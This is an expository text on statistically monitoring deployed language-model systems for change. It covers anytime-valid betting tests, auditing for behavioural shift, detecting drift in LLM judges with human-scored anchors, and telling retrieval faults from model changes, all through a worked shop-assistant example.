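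Suppose the unchanged assistant answers "30 days" with probability of at most $m = 0.1$. Let $x_t$ be 1 if answer number $t$ is "30 days" and 0 if it is "14 days". A simple bet, of the form used in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,(x_t - m)$$

where the bettor picks the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the answer. Here the stake must lie between 0 and 10, so that wealth can never become negative. With a stake of 2, each "30 days" multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each "14 days" multiplies it by 0.8. For an unchanged assistant the average factor is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the bet is fair.

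The shop raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate it will accept. For 5%, the threshold is 20. Seven answers might go like this:

| Answer | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 30 days | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 14 days | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 30 days | 2.8 | 5.02 |
| 30 days | 2.8 | 14.05 |
| 14 days | 0.8 | 11.24 |
| 30 days | 2.8 | 31.47 |

The alarm comes at the seventh answer. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, guarantees that this procedure rarely goes wrong:

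$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha$$

Here $W_t$ is the wealth after $t$ answers, and the probability is for an unchanged system. If the bettor stops on reaching 20, or after some fixed number of answers if that comes first, the average final wealth is at most 1 because all the bets are fair. If a share $p$ of such games end in an alarm, they contribute at least $20p$ to that average, so $20p \le 1$ and $p$ is at most 0.05. This bound is the same however many answers are allowed, so it also holds without a limit. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) uses this property to define an e-process, which is never negative and, for an unchanged system, has an average of at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop.

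The shop can therefore check the result after every answer and stop early or keep going, while its chance of ever having a false alarm stays below 5%. This makes the test somewhat less sensitive. If the shop had decided beforehand to collect exactly seven answers and do one ordinary test, three answers of "30 days" would have been enough to raise an alarm. With repeated checking, three in seven would bring the bettor's wealth only to about 9, which is too little to raise one.

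Normal variation in traffic can break the guarantee. Suppose an unchanged assistant answers "30 days" 20% of the time when the server is busy and less often at night, keeping the overall average at 10%. During busy hours the average factor is $0.2 \times 2.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.2$, so the bettor gains an average of 20% per answer even without a change in the assistant. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* requires bets that are fair under every distribution that counts as normal. The shop must therefore set $m$ to 0.2, the figure for the busiest hours. If an update makes the assistant answer "30 days" half the time, detection then takes about 13 answers instead of about seven.

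A long period without change also makes a later change slower to detect. With a fixed stake of 2, the bettor typically loses about 9% of its wealth per answer while the assistant is unchanged. After 100 answers almost nothing is left, and detecting that same update would take about 32 more. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) distinguishes e-processes from e-detectors, which are meant for changes that begin at an unknown time. A typical e-detector opens a new bet with wealth of 1 before each answer and adds up the wealth of all the bets, so old losses no longer delay detection. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. If the shop asks once an hour and will accept an average of one false alarm a year, its threshold has to be 8,760 instead of 20.

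### Testing whether a particular behaviour has shifted

The boots example needs only one probability. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting game to behaviours such as toxicity and adds a tolerance for changes too small to matter.

The auditor chooses a scoring function that gives each response a number between 0 and 1. The scores of the original model's responses form the baseline distribution $P$, and those of the current model form $P'$. The test starts from the hypothesis that $D(P, P') \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $D$ is the distance

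$$D(P, P') = \sup_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\big]$$

Here $b$ is a score from the original model, $b'$ is a score from the current model, and $\phi$ ranges over small neural networks whose output stays between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below one half. The distance is the largest gap, over all these networks, between a network's average output on the original model's scores and its average output on the current model's scores.

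For each prompt, the auditor does the following:

1. Send the prompt to both models and score the two responses as $b_t$ and $b'_t$.
2. Multiply the wealth by $\big(1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)\big)/e^{\varepsilon}$, using the network trained on earlier prompts only.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$.
4. If not, retrain the network on all the scores so far, so that it gets better at telling the two models apart.

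Dividing each bet's factor by $e^{\varepsilon}$ keeps the bet fair when the true distance is within the tolerance, because the average factor is then at most $(1 + \varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1. Ville's inequality therefore applies. Suppose the network gives 0.1 for the old response and −0.2 for the new one. The wealth is multiplied by 1.3 with no tolerance, and by about 1.2 with $\varepsilon = 0.076$.

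### Results on toxicity and translation

In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, saving 10 versions of each along the way. They scored responses with Perspective API, a tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of 48 repeats, and it detected the more altered ones sooner. When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

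An ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts, gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models and none for the third, while the betting test gave 4.2%, 0% and 0%. With 24 runs per model, the difference is only between two false alarms and one or none, so the mathematics supports the betting test much more strongly than this comparison does.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and translation. All five versions became more toxic on average. To choose a tolerance, the researchers measured how far the original model's scores moved when they changed only sampling settings such as temperature, which gave $\varepsilon = 0.0038$. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions every time with up to 4,000 prompts. It detected them less often as the tolerance rose towards 0.076, the distance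 between the original model and a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Surprisingly, the most toxic model was a version fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, rather than the one trained to refuse less.

In the translation experiment, a hypothetical developer wants an alarm only if quality changes by more than a better prompt would change it. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.0072$. When Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, replaced Llama, the test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

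The same procedure on larger models shows how much the result depends on the tolerance. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.0604. Replacing Llama 3 70B with Aya-23-35B, which scored 0.123, caused no alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts. Average quality had risen by more than half, but the developer had in effect declared a change of that size acceptable.

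A value of $\varepsilon$ is also hard to interpret. The researchers found that their estimate of the distance kept growing as they trained the network on more data, until they had used the entire dataset. A tolerance can therefore be interpreted only together with the sample size used to estimate the distance. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a bet whose tolerance is easier to interpret. Its factor is $1 + \lambda_i(Z_i - \delta)$, where $Z_i$ is an estimate of the quantity under test from one labelled prompt. The tolerance $\delta$ is in the same units as that quantity, so for an error rate it is a number of percentage points.

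### Any change, or a change that matters

Researchers who want to reproduce a result, and customers who pay for a fixed version, need to detect any change in the model. Tests on tokens and log probabilities suit them better than a behaviour score, which measures only one trait. Richter and colleagues suggest that a regulator who has certified a model may want a very low tolerance for change, or none.

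With no tolerance and enough prompts, though, a good test will detect any difference in the scores, even a trivial one caused by a new chip. A developer who fine-tunes a model every week already knows it has changed and needs to know whether toxicity has risen by more than $\varepsilon$. Similarly, our shop can tolerate rewording, but not more wrong answers about refunds.

A tolerance on the overall distribution can still hide changes that matter. In Vitale's safety case, an auditor who tolerated a two-point rise in unsafe answers would have approved the move, despite all the flips. The network in Richter's test receives only scores, not the prompts behind them, so opposite flips cancel out. An operator who cares about particular questions should also test them separately.

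### Choosing and renewing the baseline

The baseline should include the system's normal noise. For the shop, that means collecting answers at busy and quiet times over at least a full week, and spreading later probes over the same hours.

Richter's algorithm sends every prompt to both the original model and the current one. The provider may have withdrawn the original, so an outside auditor must often rely on stored responses. The auditor can use each response for only one bet, so 4,000 responses allow 4,000 bets. If the auditor reuses them, the network can learn the quirks of that sample and win bets even when the system hasn't changed.

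Comparing each week with the week before, rather than with a fixed baseline, hides slow drift. Suppose the share of "30 days" answers starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a week. Detecting a single week's rise with 80% probability would take about 15,000 answers from each week, so the shop would probably never notice, and after a year more than 60% of answers would be wrong. If it had kept the original baseline, about 200 answers would be enough to detect the change by week 10. The logprob survey by Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's responses with the next day's, so it could have missed gradual changes.

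Stability Monitor (Leshin et al.) avoids this by keeping the baseline until the evidence crosses the threshold. But an alarm doesn't prove that a change has lasted. In the boots example, three "30 days" answers in a row at the start raise the wealth to about 22, and one faulty server could produce all three in a minute. The shop should wait, perhaps for a day, and run a new test on new answers. If the difference is still there, it can collect a new baseline over another full week. A baseline taken right at the alarm might mix old and new behaviour if the provider is updating its servers one by one.

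Each new baseline starts a new game with a wealth of 1, which adds another chance of a false alarm. After 10 restarts at 5% each, the total risk could be about 40%. The shop can keep the total below 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first game and halving the allowance for each later one, which means thresholds of 40, 80, 160 and so on.

Renewing the baseline can also let drift build up through small steps that each look acceptable. If the shop approves five updates, each within $\varepsilon$ of the one before, the latest version may be as far as $5\varepsilon$ from the original. The shop can guard against this by keeping the first baseline permanently and testing each update against both it and the current baseline.

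## Scoring behaviour, and telling a changed system from a changed judge

A shop that has confirmed a lasting change in its assistant still has to score each answer to find out whether the new answers are better or worse.

The simplest scorer is an exact check, a program that checks a fixed condition, such as whether a reply contains "30 days" or whether a piece of code passes its tests. It always gives the same text the same score, but it can fail a correct reply that is worded unexpectedly. A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into categories or to estimate one trait, as Perspective API does for toxicity. It handles varied wording better, and its scores stay repeatable if the observer keeps a private copy of the model. A judge is a language model that rates an answer, given the question and scoring instructions. It can rate almost anything the observer can describe, such as whether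 a reply states the returns policy correctly and politely.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a classifier with a judge on the same replies. The judge, which rated replies from 1 to 7, detected every difference between the harmful and correct conditions that the classifier found, and a second judge from another model family closely agreed with it. But the classifier and the judge both missed the same hidden drift in a condition with 75% harmful examples and reasoning turned on. Agreement between scorers therefore doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

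### Misleading scores in the 2023 ChatGPT study

Exact checks caused most of the trouble in a well-known early study. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a good example of how a score can mislead. These are its results for GPT-4, with the prime-number test as it stood in the first version and after revision:

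| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 primes, first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Is this number prime? (primes and composites, revised version) | 84% | 51% |
| Code that passes as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |

The coding test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that checks programs automatically. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version added formatting marks before and after its code, which stopped the code from running. With those marks removed, the June version solved nine more problems than the March version. Some of that small gain could be chance, but programming ability clearly had not collapsed.

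The first prime-number result attracted a lot of attention, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called it "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". For GPT-3.5, the pattern was reversed. In most cases, none of the four versions did the divisions. The March version of GPT-4 would list a number's possible factors, then assert that none of them divided it. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the researchers had checked only whether the code ran as returned, not whether it was correct.

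The revised study added composites and the test with the extra text removed. Its June score of 51% is about what a system would get by always answering "composite". The March score of 84% is harder to reconcile with the critique. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right, which it couldn't have done by nearly always answering "prime". The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so a model couldn't tell from the last digit that a number was composite.

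Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that the study showed a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with a particular one. Companies rarely repeat the expensive first stage of training, which produces the capabilities, but they often fine-tune their models, which changes behaviour. The argument depends on both versions coming from the same underlying model. An outside observer can't take that for granted today, because one product name may cover several models. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the distinction doesn't help a business whose software has stopped working.

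Narayanan and Kapoor later listed prompt sensitivity among the hard problems of evaluation, and another test in the revised study illustrates it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which satisfy a simple rule about the squares of their digits. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, it rose from 27% to 32%. An observer using only one of these prompts would have reported that the model had become much worse or slightly better, depending on the prompt.

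Formatting can also make an update look better than it is. The study ran GPT-4 inside a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often didn't follow the reply format the program expected. In one case, the March version found the right answer but the program returned an error message. In another test, the prompt asked for yes or no in square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalised the first letter.

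It is sensible to store the full replies and score format and content separately. Disagreement rates also need correcting for randomness. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion-survey questions differently from the March version, but two runs of the March version also differed on 2.8%, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. That leaves about 22 percentage points that chance doesn't explain.

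A steady score can also mislead. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as the term for a measurement that looks healthy while the system is failing. It cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### A judge is another system that can drift

A judge avoids some of these problems because it can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. But most judges are themselves models behind an API, so everything that can change in the shop's assistant can change in the judge as well. Let $J_t(x, y)$ be the average score that the judge gives at time $t$ to answer $y$ to question $x$. The assistant's average score on that question is then

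$$V_t(x) = \sum_y P_t(y \mid x, s)\, J_t(x, y)$$

A fall in $V_t$ can come from a change in the system or in the judge, $J_t$. If $J_t$ changes, two identical assistants tested on different days can get different scores, so the metric is architecture-invariant only while the judge stays fixed.

*MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, records the judge's identity with every run for this reason. This helps when the judge's name changes, but if a provider replaces the model behind the same name, the log shows only that the scores changed.

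A new version of a judge model can shift scores sharply, as an experiment in peer review shows. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, before it had made its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

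To check whether the instructions had produced the gap, Guo varied the prompt and the client, the program that sends queries to the model. This part used a main sample of 24 papers, minus a few exclusions:

| Setting | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| Without the sentence "do not inflate scores, and do not deflate them either" and its preamble | 95% | 21% | 74 |
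| With a stated acceptance rate of 30% | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| With a one-line system prompt in the client | 57% | 12% | 43 |

Most of the gaps are calculated only from papers that both versions reviewed, so they differ slightly from a simple subtraction. The gap persisted in every setting. The wording and client clearly matter too, since Opus 4.6 ranged from 57% to 95%. Rerunning the same version moved only one paper across the threshold for each Opus model.

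Guo then separated the writing of a review from the scoring of it. After removing the scores from both versions' critiques, Guo asked each version to rate both sets without seeing the papers. On 79 papers, the 51-point fall splits into three parts:

- Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered acceptance by 35 points.
- Having the newer version score the same critiques raised it by 14 points.
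- The remaining fall of 30 points arose because Opus 4.6 was much more generous in its full reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone, and Opus 5.5 only slightly more generous.

A model from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, also accepted 35 points fewer when it scored the newer critiques. Much of the change therefore came from the faults the judge listed, so adjusting how it turns faults into a number wouldn't remove that part. The scoring step was also unstable. On a smaller set of 22, Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer by 14 points when the scorers could read the paper as well as the critique.

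The two Opus versions agreed more on the ranking of papers than on the ratings. On 57 papers, their percentiles had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Guo suggests a separate cutoff for each version, such as its own top 30%. This made the two versions agree more often, but it didn't measurably bring them closer to the human reviewers' scores. Guo has registered tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

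Not every new version shifts the scale this much. Five of Guo's 11 steps between consecutive generations changed acceptance by 12 points or less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four datasets, with the candidate answers held fixed. Among neighbouring versions, only the step from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion one gave a robust improvement. Stronger judges still favoured longer answers and were still influenced by the order of the answers, but less than weaker judges were.

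Changing the judge can also change the ranking. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. The newer judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a new judge scores everything half a point lower, an observer can add the half point back, but no correction can recover differences that the new scores no longer show.

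All of these comparisons are between versions with different names. A shop will face this kind of change whenever its provider retires the judge, but the comparisons don't show how much a judge changes silently under one name.

The shop can also cause judge drift itself by editing the judge's prompt. Yuchen Zhu's ICLR 2026 workshop paper, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, reports an extreme case. ChatGPT scored the same eight stored Gemini outputs under three versions of a judge prompt, and the average scores were 0.0, 8.0 and 10.0 out of 10. All eight outputs counted as breaking the required format under the first prompt, and none did under the other two. Eight outputs from one pairing of models can't show how common such jumps are, but they support Zhu's advice to fix the version of the judge and its prompt, and never to pool scores across versions.

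### Fixed answers with human scores

Fixing the judge's version works only if the provider allows it and actually keeps that version unchanged. An alternative is to measure the judge continuously. *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint by Yitao Li (2026), does this with anchors, which are stored answers that people have already scored. The shop might choose 200 old replies, have its staff rate them, and keep both the replies and the ratings unchanged. If the current judge starts scoring those replies differently, the assistant can't be the cause.

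Li's method runs two sets of e-processes, the running totals of evidence that an observer can check at any time. The main set monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every live answer, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. Each e-process in this set covers one combination of topic and quality (such as helpfulness or correctness) and tests whether the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Separating the topics matters because when Li pooled them, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

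The other set watches the strong judge. At regular intervals, the method picks an anchor $a$ at random, has the current judge score it, and computes the gap from the human score:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{y_i(a) - h(a) + 1}{2}$$

Here $y_i(a)$ is the judge's score and $h(a)$ the human one. Adding 1 and halving keeps the gap between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning agreement. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores all the anchors, and its average gap becomes the baseline $\tilde q_0$. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, as long as its disagreement stays the same. Each new gap then multiplies the wealth by

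$$1 + \lambda_i(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the stake, chosen from earlier gaps only. This bet gains if the judge has become harsher. A second bet with the sign reversed gains if it has become more lenient.

Suppose the staff scored a reply about boots 0.75 and the original judge scored it 0.80, so the gap is 0.525, and suppose the baseline is the same. A new judge scores the reply 0.60. The gap falls to 0.425, and a stake of 2 multiplies the wealth by 1.2. Five qualities and two directions make 10 bets, so the threshold for a total false-alarm rate of 10% is 100. If every anchor moved by the same amount, the wealth would pass 100 at the 26th anchor, which is position 130 if there is one anchor for every five positions in the stream.

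A changed judge can set off the main alarm too, because its scores feed both sets. Li therefore waits before blaming the product. The waiting time is the guard window, $W$, which counts positions in the stream:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither set raises an alarm | None |
| The anchors raise an alarm, at the latest $W$ positions after any main alarm | Judge |
| The main set raises an alarm, and the anchors have raised none by $W$ positions later | System |

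If only the product changes, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most the anchors' false-alarm rate, however long the window. The opposite mistake, blaming the product when the judge changed, has no such limit. It happens whenever the main alarm comes more than $W$ positions before the anchor alarm, so its frequency depends on how quickly each set detects the change. Li's conclusion describes the guarantee as covering this mistake too, but the proofs show only that more anchors, more frequent anchors or a wider window make it less likely.

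### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated stream had 1,200 positions, with any change at position 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. The main configuration had 200 anchors and used one at every fifth position.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. On the assistant replies, the method reported a changed judge in all 60 runs. Two of those alarms apparently came before the change, since only 97% count as detections in Li's comparison of detectors. On the summaries, it reported a changed judge in 50 runs and nothing in the other 10. It never reported a changed product, but this is less impressive because, as Li points out, a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm on the main set,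 which is checked only for falling scores.

A stricter judge is a harder test. Li kept the same model and told it to save the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product also got worse at the same time. The number of runs in which the method blamed the product fell as the guard window grew:

| Guard window | Assistant replies | Summaries |
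|---|---|---|
| 50 positions | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 positions | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 positions | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, the method therefore attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant replies and in all 120 on the summaries. The stricter prompt lowered the summaries' scores more, so the anchors reacted sooner. (The abstract reports 240 of 240 for the summaries, but the results table lists 120 runs.)

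Too few anchors can be worse than none, because the method then gives a confident wrong answer. One test used 50 anchors, one at every twentieth position, and artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. Although only the judge had changed, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

For comparison, Li applied a rolling z-test to the same anchor scores, checking after every new score, at the 5% level, whether the average of the latest scores differed from the baseline by more than chance would explain. This test gave a false alarm on 75% of the assistant-reply streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the anchors' e-processes. Li calls the repeated z-test standard industry practice but offers no survey to support that.

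The full method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, not counting the human ratings. When only the product got worse, it failed to report a system change in 19 of 60 runs on the assistant replies and in 4 of 60 on the summaries.

### What the method assumes, and when both change

The human scores have to stay valid. If the shop extends its returns period, an anchor that staff marked as correct becomes wrong. A judge that knows the new policy will mark it down, and the method will report judge drift. The shop would then need new human ratings and a new baseline.

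The anchors also have to resemble the live answers. Li pools them across topics, which makes it harder to notice a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as computer code. The baseline has to be accurate too. Li treats it as exact because the original judge's scores are stored, but a live judge may score the same reply slightly differently each time. An operator should therefore have the judge score every anchor several times before monitoring starts.

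A verdict of "system" means that an apparently unchanged judge now gives the live answers lower scores, but the answers may not be worse. For example, if an update shortens the assistant's replies, a judge biased towards long answers may score them lower even though customers get the same information.

When the judge and the product change together, the method reports "judge" by design, because the main alarm depends on scores that the shop can no longer trust. The figure of 110 out of 120 therefore includes 53 runs in which the product really had got worse but the verdict didn't show it. The rule also sets no limit on how early the anchor alarm can come, so unless the shop resets the monitor, a judge change in March would make it label a genuine product failure in June as "judge".

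After a "judge" verdict, the shop should compute a new anchor baseline and a new normal level for the product. It has to base the normal level on answers from before the alarm, since current ones may already be worse. If the shop has kept those earlier answers, the new judge can score them alongside the current ones, and any remaining difference suggests that the assistant has changed too.

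## Telling retrieval changes from model changes

Once the shop has ruled out a change in the judge, it still has to find out which part of the assistant changed, because it can repair its own index but can only complain to the provider about the model. Identifying that part from answers alone requires assumptions about which questions depend on which component, but an outside observer can choose questions that make those assumptions plausible. An operator can get stronger evidence by restoring old components.

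### Three sets of questions for an outside observer

An observer who has only the API can send three sets of probes:

- no-document questions, such as "What is 17 × 23?", which the model can answer by itself
- supplied-passage questions, where the observer pastes in the text that contains the answer, such as the returns policy, and then asks about it
- index questions, such as "How long do I have to return boots?", where the answer is in the index and the observer supplies nothing

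A question that comes with the relevant passage tests whether the model can use a document. A question that the system must answer from its index also tests whether the search finds the document. If accuracy falls only on the second kind, the search is the most likely cause.

The supplied-passage and index sets can contain the same questions, asked once with the passage and once without, so that neither set has harder questions. The observer should start a new conversation for every question, because a passage pasted in earlier could supply the answer to a later index question.

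Good index questions are hard to write because the model may have learned the answer in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports that a model without retrieval correctly answered 28.6% of 1,000 questions about public facts. A product with a broken index would still answer many such questions correctly. Questions about private, obscure or very recent facts are safer. The observer can also screen questions by putting them to the same model without retrieval, if the provider offers it.

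### Dated facts and knowledge gaps

A smaller set of dated facts, which changed in the source documents at known times, gives more detail. Suppose the shop raised its delivery fee from £4 to £5 on 1 September. If the assistant still quotes £4 in October, it is probably using an old copy of the page. If it quotes £5 for some weeks and then goes back to £4, someone may have restored a backup, or a new ranking method may rank the old page higher. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) points out that a new document can make a stored answer invalid, so the observer should record the dates on which each answer is correct.

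Knowledge-gap questions ask for something that the index doesn't contain. A product whose job is to answer from its documents should decline them. Do Rosario and colleagues found theirs by accident. They had collected one web document for each of their 1,000 questions, and 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They uploaded the same collection to three commercial products and asked each question three times, which gave 54 trials per product on the gap questions:

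| Product | Gap questions answered | Correct among those | Accuracy on all questions | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 86.6% | 11.1% |

More than half of Gemini's answers to the gap questions were correct, even though the documents didn't support them. Those facts must have come from the model's training. A plain accuracy score counts such answers as successes, so it can hide that retrieval contributed nothing.

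The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the three vendors, and have released their logs so that others can check the figures. Eighteen questions are too few to separate OpenAI's product from CustomGPT.ai's, but the gap between those two and Gemini's is much larger than the uncertainty. Because of an oversight, only the Gemini and OpenAI products were told to decline when the documents had no answer. Gemini's high rate is therefore not due to a missing instruction.

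The change in a product's own rate is the useful figure for monitoring. Suppose the shop's assistant starts answering gap questions that it used to decline. If it answers correctly and the facts are private, someone has probably added the missing documents. If it invents the answers, the model or its instructions have probably changed.

The observer should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a search failure can increase either one, depending on the product. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times on questions that the documents did cover, and 258 of those times its search had returned no citations. If search broke in a product like that, the index questions would produce more refusals, while a product that answers almost everything would give more wrong answers.

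### What each kind of change should affect

The table lists what an observer should expect if the assumptions hold:

| Change | No-document | Supplied-passage | Index | Dated facts | Knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or edited documents | Steady | Steady | Moves on the topics concerned | Move to newer values | Some become answerable |
| New search method | Steady | Steady | Moves on many topics | May move either way | Mostly steady |
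| New model weights | Moves | Moves | Moves | Mostly steady | May move |
| Edited system prompt | May move | May move | May move | Mostly steady | Often move |

A new model and an edited system prompt look similar here, and separating them takes other probes.

A retrieval change can also have several causes. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) lists faults that can arise in the embedding model, in the database and its similarity settings, or in the rule for how many passages to return. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures how often answers are lost when the software cuts documents into passages, before any search takes place. It also separates retrieval errors from packing errors, which occur after a passage is found, when the software fits it into the model's input. An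 outsider can rarely tell these causes apart, but the range of topics affected gives a clue. If all the newly wrong answers concern product returns, somebody probably edited the returns pages, whereas a new search method is more likely if they concern everything from boots to gift cards.

### A worked example with 200 questions per set

Suppose an observer has 200 questions in each of the three main sets and measures accuracy before and after an alarm. Here are two results that the observer might get:

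| Set | Before | After, if one set falls | After, if all sets fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-document | 62% | 62% | 55% |
| Supplied-passage | 94% | 93% | 86% |
| Index | 88% | 71% | 79% |

When one set falls, the index questions lose 17 points and the supplied-passage questions lose one. The difference between the two losses is

$$(88 - 71) - (94 - 93) = 16 \text{ points}$$

To see whether chance could produce this, the observer adds up the sampling variance of the four accuracies involved:

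$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{200}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

where $p_k$ is each accuracy written as a fraction. The 95% interval is 16 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 to 25 points. Zero is well outside it, so the index questions really did suffer more, which suggests a retrieval problem.

This calculation treats every answer as independent. Asking the same questions before and after usually gives a narrower interval, because easy questions tend to stay easy. If 40 index answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, and the corresponding counts in the supplied-passage set were five and three, the interval would be about 9 to 23 percentage points.

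When scores fall on all three sets, the losses are 7, 8 and 9 points. The index questions lose only one point more than the supplied-passage questions, with an interval of about −8 to 10. The average loss is 8 points, with an interval of about 3.5 to 12.5, so something has changed, and the best explanation is a shared cause such as new weights or an edited system prompt. A retrieval fault could also be lowering scores by several points, but 200 questions per set are too few to reveal it.

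Comparing point losses is slightly unfair to the search, because a model that reads documents less well will also do worse on the index questions. A simple model corrects for this. Let $r$ be the share of index questions for which the right passage reaches the model, $a$ the accuracy with that passage and $g$ the accuracy without it. Then

$$\text{index accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,g$$

For private facts, $g$ is close to zero, and the supplied-passage set gives an estimate of $a$. The starting value of $r$ is $0.88/0.94$, or about 94%. When only the index-set score falls, $r$ drops to $0.71/0.93$, or 76%, so the search apparently fails on nearly one question in four. When the scores on all the sets fall, $r$ is $0.79/0.86$, or 92%, so the search works almost as well as before.

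### Do the three sets behave as expected?

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) used the same three conditions in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They combined four search methods with three small language models and tested them with no documents, with only the correct documents, and with a real search. They checked whether each output contained the expected answer, so they needed no judge.

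A model's score without documents did not predict its score with the correct documents. Mistral 7B's own knowledge varied across datasets, but it was the best of the three models at using documents. A steady result on the no-document questions therefore can't rule out a new model, and the observer needs the supplied-passage set to do that.

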